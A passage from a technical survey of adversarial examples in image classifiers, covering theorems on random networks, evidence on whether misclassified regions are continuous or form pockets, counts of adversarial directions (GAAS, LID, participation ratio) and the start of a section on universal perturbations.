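The small distance at the start of training on CIFAR-10 suggests that some of the closeness exists before a network learns anything. Several theorems about networks with random weights support this. In an early paper in this line of work, *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued that changing about as many pixels as there are classes is usually enough to produce any chosen label. But their argument lets those pixels take any value, so it has little bearing on regions within a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance of an input.

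Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

f(x) = (1/√h) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_hψ(w_h·x)]

The network has d inputs and h hidden units. The vectors w₁ to w_h are random with length about 1, each a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The label is the sign of f. An input x has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size.

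For smooth responses, the proof rests on three estimates, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output f(x) is at most a moderate constant, whatever the number of inputs.
2. The length of the gradient at x is also roughly constant, so if f were linear, a step of constant length along the gradient would change the sign.
3. The gradient hardly changes over any distance much shorter than √d, so f really is almost linear over such a step.

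A single gradient step therefore changes the label, and the step is only about 1/√d as long as the input. ReLU networks need a separate argument because their gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off, but the result is the same for networks with considerably more units than inputs. In experiments with one hidden layer, a gradient step changed the output's sign for every input tested once d and h were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers gave the same result at larger sizes.

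Here, unlike in Tanay and Griffin's experiment, higher dimension brings the boundary closer relative to the input's length. Random weights are unrelated to the input, so most pixels' contributions cancel, and the output stays near 1 while the input's length grows with √d. A trained classifier's weights match features of the images, so the contributions of many pixels add up to a large score, which keeps the boundary at a distance. The theorem doesn't account for this match. Its "adversarial examples" are also changes of label rather than mistakes, since a random network has no correct labels.

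Bubeck and colleagues' estimates imply that many perpendicular directions change the label, though they do not count them. In wide networks with smooth responses, treating f as linear over a step of length L causes an error of at most about L²/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Crossing the boundary in k perpendicular directions takes steps of length proportional to √k, so the error is at most about k/√d, which is small when k is well below √d. The number of perpendicular directions that change the label therefore grows almost as fast as √d, while the steps remain short compared with the input.

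Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to deeper networks with a fixed number of layers. They again found a perturbation of relative size about 1/√d and attributed it to the networks' functions being very close to linear. The adversarial regions should therefore be locally broad in these networks too, although the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of activation functions.

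Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the effect can disappear in very deep networks. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of the number of inputs, a random ReLU network may compute almost the same output everywhere, so there is no nearby decision boundary to cross. They leave open whether networks that start from random weights stay nearly linear after training.

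## Are adversarial regions continuous?

If decision boundaries are nearly flat close to ordinary images, the misclassified inputs beyond them should form continuous regions. Researchers have tested this by recording a network's labels along lines and planes through an image, and by adding random noise to see how often the label changes.

### Along a line

Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST image of a 4 forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and recorded the scores a maxout network gave the ten digits. Plotted against the step size ε, the scores formed straight segments. The network classified the image correctly only near the original, and beyond that its wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples occupy "contiguous regions" of this line, not "fine pockets".

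Maxout networks are piecewise linear, so the straight segments are partly a result of their design. The evidence against isolated pockets is that the label did not switch back and forth, as it could have if the segments had been short enough.

Much of the stable stretch lies beyond any sensible perturbation budget, where the image is no longer recognizable. Maxout networks label even meaningless images confidently. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a maxout network 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, it assigned some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of them. Only the stretch just past the boundary is useful, and the plot covers a single image.

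*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) measured the same thing across many CIFAR-10 images using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and returns the image to within the budget after each one. On the straight line from an original to its adversarial example, the wrong label overtook the correct one 43% of the way on average. If each line crosses the boundary only once, the remaining 57% lies inside the adversarial region.

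### Across a plane

Measuring how wide a region is requires looking in more than one direction. Goodfellow's 2016 lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, presented maps of planes through image space that he had made with David Warde-Farley and Nicolas Papernot. Some planes contained an adversarial direction and others were random. Levine's Berkeley lecture slides, *Adversarial Examples*, describe a map with one adversarial and one random direction. In that map, the label changes cleanly on one side along the adversarial direction and varies little along the perpendicular one, which suggests that the boundary is mostly linear.

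If a plane contains the shortest path from an image to a flat boundary, the boundary appears as a straight line at its true distance. In a random plane through an image with n pixel values, it typically appears about √(n/2) times as far away, or about 39 times for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. A map of a random plane can therefore show no errors even when the boundary is very close.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) drew planes that each passed through a correctly classified image and two errors they had already found, one produced by Gaussian noise and one by PGD. In one plane for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), both errors lay in the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge. In the ImageNet plane, the PGD error was 0.189 in ℓ2 distance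 from the original photograph of a panda, and a typical noisy image was more than 150 times as far away.

They also averaged many noise errors around one CIFAR-10 image. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so the result was only 0.33 from the original, but the network still misclassified it, with a probability of 55.3%. This has to happen if the errors lie behind a flat boundary, because any average of points behind the boundary is also behind it. If the errors were in separate pockets, the average would usually land between them. The PGD error for this image was 0.12 from the original and had a probability of 61.4%. Moving it another 0.07 in the same direction raised the probability to 99%, so the attack had stopped at the edge of a region that continued in that direction.

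When the PGD error and the noise error had different wrong labels, the picture no longer resembled a single half-space. In a plane through the original and two noise errors, both errors lay close to the boundary, which seemed to stay well away from the original. A flat boundary could produce this second picture. If the boundary is 0.12 from the original, it would typically appear about 1.7 away in such a plane, because neither noise error points along the shortest path to it.

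Two errors that are connected within a plane are also connected in the full space, because any path in the plane is also a path in the full space. The maps are drawn from a finite grid of points, however, so a very thin gap could go unnoticed. Errors that are separate in the plane may still be connected in the full space. On MNIST, a path between them could go around the gap through the other 782 dimensions.

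A plane can also miss the nearest error. For the panda photograph, an attack that allowed any wrong label found an image 0.024 from the original that the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur. This error is about eight times closer than the PGD error in the plane. A single map also can't show how many directions are adversarial, because a plane contains at most two perpendicular directions.

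### Noise around ordinary images

Noise tests perturb an image in random directions rather than ones chosen by an attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Around images that a gradient attack could fool, they tried 2,000 random perturbations with lengths 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that of the successful attack. Even the longest rarely changed the predicted label, although they made an aeroplane hard for a person to recognise.

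Sutton and colleagues explain this with a model in which the boundary is flat. Two classes of points fill two balls of radius 1 in n dimensions. The boundary runs halfway between the centres, at a small distance a from each. In two or three dimensions such balls would overlap heavily, but in a space of enough dimensions they share almost none of their volume. If the points are spread evenly, the paper's theorems give three bounds:

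- The share of points that the classifier gets wrong is at most ½(1 − a²)^(n/2).
- The share of points that some perturbation of length L can push across the boundary is at least 1 − ½(1 − (L − a)²)^(n/2), for L between a and 1 + a.
- The chance that a random perturbation of length up to L, with L greater than a, causes an error is at most (1 − (a/(1 + L))²)^(n/2).

With 10,000 dimensions and a = 0.05, the classifier gets fewer than 2 points in a million wrong. An attacker who can move each point by up to 0.1 can fool it on more than 99.999% of points, but random perturbations of length up to 0.5 cause an error at most 0.4% of the time. In so many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre, so almost every point is about 0.05 from the boundary, but random perturbations move points only slightly toward it. Sutton and colleagues prove similar results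 for more general data and some curved boundaries.

The CIFAR-10 results also roughly fit a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat and its distance from the image equaled the length of the attack's perturbation, a random perturbation ten times as long would cross it only if its component toward the boundary were 5.5 standard deviations above average. That would almost never happen in 2,000 attempts. The occasional successes mean either that some boundaries bend toward the image or that the attack missed the shortest path.

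Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to predict how close the nearest error should be. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel makes a model misclassify a share μ of the noisy copies of an image. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the image is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies that the boundary is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image at this noise level is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far.

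For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time. They used it to predict the distance to the nearest error, then compared that prediction with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most of the points they plotted, each summarising 50 images, lay close to the prediction. This held for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training and for networks trained on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

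Predictions for single images were rougher. In the panda plane the formula gave 0.246, and PGD found an error at 0.189. In the CIFAR-10 plane the paper gives a prediction of 0.081, and PGD found an error at 0.159. (The stated noise error rate of 0.21% would actually give about 0.115; a prediction of 0.081 fits a rate of 2.1%.)

This agreement is hard to explain if the errors lie in small pockets. A pocket 0.23 from the original would contain almost none of the noisy images, which lie about 5.5 away, so the error rate under noise would not indicate how close the pocket was. If the two kinds of error belong to one region with a nearly flat edge, as in the planes, each measurement predicts the other.

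Ford and colleagues also used a theorem about Gaussian noise that holds for error regions of any shape. If the noise has standard deviation σ and causes an error rate μ below 50%, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A half-space reaches this limit. Spreading the same share of errors over many scattered pockets would put an error much closer to a typical noisy image. The distances the researchers measured with PGD were close to the limit, as expected for half-spaces. However, PGD can find an error without ruling out closer ones. If it missed tiny pockets nearby, the true distances are shorter and match those for half-spaces less closely.

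One MNIST network, trained on adversarial examples to resist small ℓ∞ changes, did not fit this pattern. It apparently resisted them by applying a threshold to each pixel. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. A network can therefore become harder to attack with small changes but more vulnerable to noise, which the flat-boundary formula does not allow for.

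### Noise around adversarial examples

The main evidence for pockets comes from adding noise to the adversarial examples themselves. They often lose their wrong label, as they would if correctly classified points surrounded them. But an adversarial example just behind a flat boundary is fragile too. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can bring it back. If the example lies a distance t beyond the boundary, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ returns it to the correct side with probability

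Φ(−t/σ)

Suppose an adversarial example lies a distance t past a locally flat decision boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each direction. The probability that the noise pushes it back across the boundary is 50% at t = 0, 16% at t = σ and 2.3% at t = 2σ. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops almost exactly at t = 0, so its examples look fragile even if the region past the boundary is large.

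The number of pixels also affects the result. The table assumes a flat boundary and noise with the same ℓ2 length as the adversarial perturbation. The overshoot is how far the example lies past the boundary, as a percentage of the perturbation's length.

| Overshoot | Returned by noise, 784 pixel values | Returned by noise, 146,523 pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 35% |
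| 1% | 39% | less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.3% | practically none |

In an early noise test, described in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear classifier and a convolutional network for MNIST, and OverFeat, a large network for ImageNet. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label. They then added noise with a variance from 1/32 to 32 times that of the perturbation, drawing 100 random samples per image at each noise level.

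They needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move every image out of its adversarial region, especially for OverFeat. They concluded that the regions are "not isolated", although the original images' labels were much more stable under noise. Both findings are less informative about the size of the regions in light of the table. For images with as many pixel values as OverFeat's, an adversarial example needs to overshoot the boundary by only 1% to survive noise as large as its perturbation. The original images are more stable because they are a whole perturbation's length from the boundary.

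The linear classifier serves as a control because its regions have flat sides and cannot contain pockets. Weak noise still returned a larger share of its adversarial images to the correct class than of the convolutional network's, so fragility under weak noise is not evidence that an image lies in a pocket.

Some of the ImageNet results do conflict with a flat boundary. With added noise of the same variance as the perturbation, nearly every adversarial image either kept its wrong label in all 100 samples or lost it in all of them. A flat boundary can explain the first outcome but not the second, because noise would move no more than about half of the samples back across it. Where an image always lost its wrong label, the region with that label must narrow around the image. However, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so some of those samples may have moved to another wrong label and still been misclassified.

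Roth and colleagues found clearer signs of curvature. Their detector adds noise to an image many times and averages the change in the gap between the predicted label's score and each other label's score. If the scores were linear, upward and downward changes would cancel, and the average would be zero for every image. Around adversarial examples, noise tended to shift the scores toward the correct class. The detector caught 99.1% of PGD examples on a large CIFAR-10 network and at least 99.6% on five ImageNet networks, with false alarms on at most 1.9% of ordinary images.

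Closeness to the boundary does not explain this. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, slightly farther than the original images at 0.27. The budget of 8/255 per pixel limits the perturbation to an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Random noise of that length has a standard deviation of about 0.03 in any one direction, so crossing a flat boundary 0.37 away would take a shift of about 12 standard deviations.

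But Roth and colleagues found that the average probability of the correct class rose when they moved about the perturbation's length away from adversarial examples, in either direction along random lines perpendicular to the perturbation. They describe an "adversarial cone" surrounded, statistically speaking, by the correct class, so the decision boundary has to bend around the example.

A cone is narrower than a half-space, but it can still be continuous and extend far from the image. An average over random directions also gives little information about a few dozen special ones, because a random step is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Adding noise generally did not restore the correct label, whose probability rose on average but never became the highest.

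Attackers can also find adversarial examples that noise disturbs much less. When Roth and colleagues optimised their attack over 100 noisy copies of each image, detection on the large CIFAR-10 network fell to 71.4%. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), later researchers exposed further flaws in the test by designing an attack against it.

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) describe natural images as lying close to small "pockets" of misclassified points that random noise is unlikely to hit. On 1,000 ImageNet images, an ordinary attack produced examples whose predicted probabilities changed much more under noise than those of real images. But when they also optimized the attack to keep predictions steady under noise, its examples became about as stable as real images after roughly 100 steps, and later more stable.

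The stable examples lay deeper inside the region of the wrong label. A second gradient attack needed more steps to change their class than to change the class of real images, and Yu and colleagues used this difference to detect them. But against the strongest attack they tried, the combined detector caught only 49% of adversarial images while rejecting 20% of ordinary ones. The misclassified regions near these photographs were therefore hard to hit at random, but large enough that examples deep inside them kept the wrong label when noise was added.

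## How many independent directions are adversarial?

Tramèr and colleagues designed the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace method (GAAS) to count adversarial directions, which neither maps of planes nor random noise can do. The method builds as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible, each partly aligned with the input gradient. The researchers then test each one on the network.

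### The lemma behind the count

Write g for the input gradient at an image x. If the loss is nearly linear around x, a perturbation r raises it by r·g. Suppose the loss has to rise by γ before the label changes. A perturbation of length ε whose angle to g has cosine α raises the loss by εα‖g‖, so the smallest cosine that works is

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

The paper prints this ratio upside down, as ε‖g‖/γ. The ratio is a cosine, so it cannot exceed 1, but the printed version does whenever a step along the gradient raises the loss by more than γ. Tramèr and colleagues repeat the error in their next sentence, where the number of directions rises with γ and falls as the budget grows.

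The remaining question is how many mutually perpendicular unit vectors can each have a cosine of at least α with g. By the lemma, the maximum is either 1/α², rounded down, or the number of dimensions, d, whichever is smaller.

The upper limit on k comes from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared lengths of g's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖g‖². Each of the k vectors contributes at least α²‖g‖² to that sum, so k is at most 1/α². k also can't exceed d, because d dimensions contain at most d perpendicular directions.

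This maximum is achievable. Given k coordinate axes, the diagonal that makes the same angle with all of them has a cosine of 1/√k with each axis, which is at least α if k is at most 1/α². Rotating the axes and diagonal together until the diagonal points along g turns the axes into the required vectors. The box corner cut off by a flat wall, described earlier, is the case k = 3.

Substituting the correct α gives a maximum of (ε‖g‖/γ)² directions, rounded down. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance m, then γ = m‖g‖, and the count becomes

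(ε/m)², rounded down

Solving the √k rule for k gives the number of independent adversarial directions as (perturbation budget / distance to the boundary)². If the boundary is at distance 1 from an MNIST image, a budget of 1 gives one direction, 5 gives 25, 10 gives 100 and 28 gives all 784, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The count changes with the budget while the boundary stays the same, so it is not a fixed dimension of the region beyond the boundary.

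Nobody knows γ in advance for a real network, so Tramèr and colleagues try several values and keep the one whose set contains the most perturbations that fool the network. Their construction works only for perturbations bounded in the ℓ2 norm, and they leave other norms, such as ℓ∞, as an open problem.

### Counts on MNIST

With an ℓ2 budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 adversarial directions per image on a small fully connected network, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. A convolutional network had 15.18 on average. (The average of about 25 directions that also fool a second network, mentioned earlier, matches the flat-boundary count of 25 only by coincidence.)

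At this budget, a flat boundary would be about 0.75 from the image if it allowed 44 directions and about 0.35 away if it allowed 200. For a similar network in the same paper, the average distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and a flat boundary that far away allows only nine directions.

These figures can still be compatible with flat boundaries. The count depends on the inverse square of the distance to the boundary, so a few images very close to it can dominate the average count. If half of the images were 0.5 from the boundary and half were 2.78 from it, the average distance would be 1.64, but the average count would be about 50.

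Having several possible wrong labels may also add to the number of independent adversarial directions, since perpendicular steps can cross into different labels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that producing a chosen wrong label takes only slightly larger perturbations than producing any wrong label, which suggests that several boundaries often lie at similar distances from the input.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of these directions are adversarial. Random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the directions span fooled the fully connected network in 99% of cases and the convolutional one in 80%.

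The paper does not specify how the mixtures are weighted, and a flat boundary predicts different results for different weightings. If the weights can be positive or negative, and the boundary is just close enough to allow the full count of adversarial directions, only about 16% of the mixtures would succeed, because the rest fall short of the boundary or point away from it. If all the weights are positive, every mixture would succeed, because each is at least as closely aligned with the gradient as the directions it combines.

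We would expect the 99% result if the weights were positive and the boundary nearly flat. If the weights had both signs, the result would mean that the network makes errors in almost every direction in the span, including the reverse of the gradient. The convolutional network's 80% result allows for a more curved boundary.

### Searches that find fewer directions

Tramèr and colleagues tried two other methods on the fully connected network and found far fewer directions. One uses a second-order approximation of the loss, which includes curvature. It finds the best perturbation, then repeatedly looks for the best one perpendicular to those already found. The researchers replaced the network's ReLU units with smooth ones for this method, because a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

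This method found exactly 1.00 adversarial direction per image. The curvature terms were small, so the best perturbation pointed almost straight along the gradient, and the best perturbation perpendicular to the gradient failed. The method would also find only one direction if the boundary were flat, because every step perpendicular to the gradient would run parallel to the boundary. The low count therefore results from taking the steepest direction first and is compatible with a broad adversarial region.

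The other method uses convex optimisation, which can find exact solutions to problems with a suitable shape. It searches only the region containing the original image in which a ReLU network is linear. It found an adversarial example for 93% of images, with an average of 2.58 perpendicular adversarial directions and a maximum of 47.

The average is low partly because the search stays within a single linear piece of the network, and these pieces are small. An adversarial region can extend across many pieces, and the search misses the parts outside its own. On a deeper network, the search found no adversarial directions for any image tested at the same budget, although FGSM always succeeded. The directions it did find elsewhere transferred poorly.

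Each count is therefore a minimum: it shows that at least that many perpendicular directions exist, and a better search could find more.

Perpendicular adversarial directions have also been found outside images. Tramèr and colleagues tested a malware detector on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, using 1,000 yes-or-no features to describe each app. They divided the most influential features into groups of at most ten. The groups shared no features, so flipping each one changed the app in a direction perpendicular to the others. On average, 42 groups fooled the detector when flipped one at a time, while flipping ten random features did not raise its error rate.

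### What pixel limits do to the angles

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) concludes that the published GAAS dimension counts rest on "ill-defined subspaces", because clipping changes the angles between the perturbations. Some perturbations would push pixel values below 0 or above 1, so Tramèr and colleagues clip these values back to the valid range before they reach the network. Among perturbations for 100 images, no pair was still exactly perpendicular after clipping, and in one test the angles clustered well below 90°.

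The angles shrink because most pixels in an MNIST image are black. A black pixel can only get brighter, so after clipping, any two perturbations that change it both brighten it. As a rough guide, suppose every pixel is black and two perturbations change the pixels by independent amounts drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The perturbations start out almost perpendicular, but clipping removes the negative changes and leaves an angle of about 71° between them.

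Directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular to be nearly independent, and 85° apart would be enough. But the count loses its meaning if the angles are much smaller. Any solid region contains 784 directions of which none is a combination of the others, because they can all be almost parallel. The average of 44.28 is therefore best read as the number of distinct attacks that worked, and the number of perpendicular directions may be lower. The same paper's distance analysis on MNIST includes images with at least eight adversarial dimensions.

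### Attacks confined to random subspaces

Researchers can limit an attacker to a few random directions and measure how much harder the attack becomes, instead of counting successful directions. Fawzi and colleagues choose a random s-dimensional subspace through an image with d pixel values, then look for the smallest perturbation within it that changes the classifier's label.

If the boundary is flat, an attacker restricted to a random s-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space can use only the part of the gradient that lies in that subspace. That part is typically √(s/d) times as long as the whole gradient, so the shortest successful perturbation in the subspace is about √(d/s) times as long as the shortest one overall. An attacker who can use 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long. A single random direction (s = 1) gives the factor of √d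 mentioned earlier.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that nearly the same rule holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. The condition gets stricter as the subspace gets smaller, because the perturbations are longer and the boundary can bend more over that distance. They tested the rule on 1,000 images for each of four networks, one trained on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. In subspaces with a quarter of the dimensions, the perturbations were on average within about 1% of the predicted length. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, they were 4% to 10% longer than predicted. Individual results varied most on MNIST, where 1% is only about eight dimensions.

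A perturbation from the subspace can look like text instead of noise. Fawzi and colleagues built one from shifted and resized copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Added faintly to a photograph, it made a network label the picture a pineapple.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how often PGD attacks restricted to random subspaces succeed within a given perturbation budget. They tested an MNIST network, a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet ResNet50. In some subspaces the attack could change only randomly chosen pixel values, while others were spanned by random perpendicular directions. For each norm, they plotted the success rate against the budget, with one curve per subspace dimension.

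The curves nearly coincided once the researchers rescaled the budget. The success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(s/d) for an ℓ2 budget and on ε·s/d for an ℓ∞ budget. An attacker limited to a quarter of the dimensions needs twice the ℓ2 budget or four times the ℓ∞ budget to succeed as often as one who can use all of them.

The linear score from earlier explains the difference between the norms. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a random quarter of the pixels provides about a quarter of the largest possible shift, so ε has to be four times as large. Under an ℓ2 budget, the shift depends on the length of the weight vector. A random quarter of the weights has about half the full length, so ε has to be about twice as large. The rule worked less well for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the changes across all pixels.

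Godfrey and colleagues found that attack success rates fell sharply only when the attacker could use less than about 10% of the dimensions. This threshold applies to the perturbation budgets they tested, since an attacker with a larger budget can succeed in a smaller subspace. They also chose their subspaces at random, and an attacker who chooses one carefully can do better.

For a flat boundary, the subspace result and the GAAS count contain the same information. An attack in a random s-dimensional subspace typically succeeds when s is at least d·(m/ε)², which is d divided by the unrounded GAAS count. A larger budget ε therefore lowers the required s and raises the GAAS count. The table shows this for an MNIST image at distance 1 from a flat boundary, again ignoring pixel limits.

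| What is counted | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the adversarial region itself | 784 | 784 |
| Perpendicular directions found by taking the steepest first | 1 | 1 |
| Largest number of perpendicular adversarial directions | 25 | 100 |
| Dimensions a random subspace typically needs to contain an adversarial example | about 31 | about 8 |

All four numbers are counts of the dimensions involved in the same attack on the same boundary. Saying that adversarial examples are "25-dimensional" means little without the perturbation budget and the counting method.

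### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) estimates dimension from distances between data points. If points are spread evenly, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid block. The growth rate therefore indicates the number of dimensions. If F(r) is the share of data points within distance r of x, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at x is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero.

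In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances r₁ to r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −k / [ln(r₁/r_k) + … + ln(r_k/r_k)]

Each estimate uses 20 or 30 neighbours from a random batch of 100 images. The distance between two images is the distance between the values they produce in one layer of the network, and the estimate is repeated for every layer. A simple classifier combines the estimates to decide whether an image is adversarial.

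Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have higher LID values because a perturbation can change every pixel, while ordinary images occupy a space with far fewer dimensions. They interpret the true LID of an adversarial example as the dimension of the adversarial region around it. But their calculation uses only ordinary images as neighbours, so the estimate depends on how those images are arranged around the adversarial example, not on other misclassified points.

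Being farther from the data can by itself raise the dimension estimate. For example, if 20 points lie along a straight line at intervals of 0.1, ten on each side of a central position, the formula gives about 1.3 from that position. From a position one unit off the line, it gives about 5.1 because the points are now at similar distances, even though they still lie on a line.

LID initially did well as a detector. Ma and colleagues measured the chance that it ranks a random adversarial example above a random ordinary or noisy image, so guessing would score 50%. Against an attack that searches for small successful perturbations, it scored 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

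On the CIFAR-10 network, however, the LID estimates separated adversarial from ordinary images only in the last, fully connected layers, and most clearly in the output. They did not separate them in the input layer, where LID is computed from distances between the images themselves. The estimates therefore reflected the network's processing more than the shape of a region in image space.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that the results depended heavily on where the attack stopped. The attack has a confidence setting that makes it continue past the boundary until the wrong label leads by a chosen margin. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of examples with no required margin but only 43% with a margin of 20, even though they had trained it on the same attack with the same margin. Training it on a mixture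 of margins made it worse, and it then caught less than 45% at every margin.

An attack that keeps the sum of absolute changes small was also harder to detect. In one version, the detector caught 43% of the attack's examples on CIFAR-10, even with no required margin.

Lu and colleagues also tested examples made on a different network. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1% of those made with no required margin, but most of these had failed to fool the target. The MNIST examples with a margin of 40 are more informative because they left the target only 5% accurate, and the detector caught 36% of them.

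A measure of the region's dimension should not depend so much on how far past the boundary an attack goes. These detection rates show that adversarial regions in general do not reliably have the high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) seen near the boundary, although the rates do not show exactly how the LID estimates changed.

### The inputs a network assigns to a class

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) starts from the small number of dimensions that real images occupy. It uses codimension, the number of dimensions in the whole space minus the number in the surface that contains the data. Codimension does not depend on the budget or on a trained network, so it counts all the independent directions that lead off the surface, whether or not a short step in them causes an error.

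Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the corresponding set for a network: all the inputs to which it gives a certain label with more than 90% probability. To sample this set, they start from images of random static and follow the gradient until the probability passes 90%. They then calculate the participation ratio, which measures how evenly the samples vary across directions:

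(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

Each λ is the variance along one of d perpendicular axes fitted to the samples. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and d if it is equal along all of them.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real images of a single class it was about 10. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, it was over 135,000, and it was about as high for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". A second estimator, based on the distances to each sample's two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 for real images and at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network, which is only a lower limit because there were too few samples to measure a set of such high dimension.

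Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because such a set fills so much of the space that every image must lie close to it. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower participation ratios, though the most robust still had a ratio of about 250. A few of their classes came much closer to the value for real images, and some samples generated from random noise looked like recognisable animals only in such classes.

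High values are less surprising than they seem. By the continuity argument from the discussion of rational numbers, the set of inputs to which a network assigns a label with more than 90% probability has the full 3,072 dimensions if it contains any point inside the cube. The participation ratio measures the set's spread rather than its dimension, and the search starts from random static, which already has a ratio of 3,072. If a small change to static is enough to make a network classify it as a cat, the samples remain almost as spread out as static. The sampling method therefore explains part of the link that Salvatore and colleagues found between a high ratio and a short distance from static.

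A high ratio also does not guarantee adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin's classifier, which separates half-black images from half-white ones, assigns each label half of a cube with 10,000 dimensions, so the ratio for either label would be close to 10,000. Yet no perturbation of up to 0.25 per pixel makes it misclassify those images. Static is close to the boundary because its average brightness is near mid-grey, but the half-black and half-white images are far from it.

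Salvatore and colleagues illustrate their argument by modelling the set as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. As its dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50, which corresponds to a fall in distance from about 22 to 7. A distance of 7 is still four times the length of the longest perturbation within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel.

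## Do the same directions work on different inputs?

Each count of perpendicular directions describes the surroundings of a single image. Goodfellow and colleagues made the stronger claim that a perturbation's direction matters more than its starting point, so the same perturbation should fool a model on many different clean images.

For a linear model with two labels, the same direction works on different images because the model's weights don't change with the image. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with logistic regression, a linear classifier, which they trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They added a single pattern, the signs of the weights, to images of one digit and subtracted it from images of the other. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. They did not report a comparable test for a deep network, whose gradient varies from image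 to image.

### One perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, ran such a test on six ImageNet networks. They call a perturbation universal if adding it to natural images changes the network's label for most of them. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a set of training images one by one:

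1. Add v to the image x. If the label changes, move on to the next image.
2. If it does not, find the smallest extra change Δv that pushes x + v across the decision boundary.
3. Add Δv to v. If the result exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not.

The algorithm repeats this until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images. The researchers used DeepFool for the second step. This attack treats the boundary as flat, steps to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the label changes.

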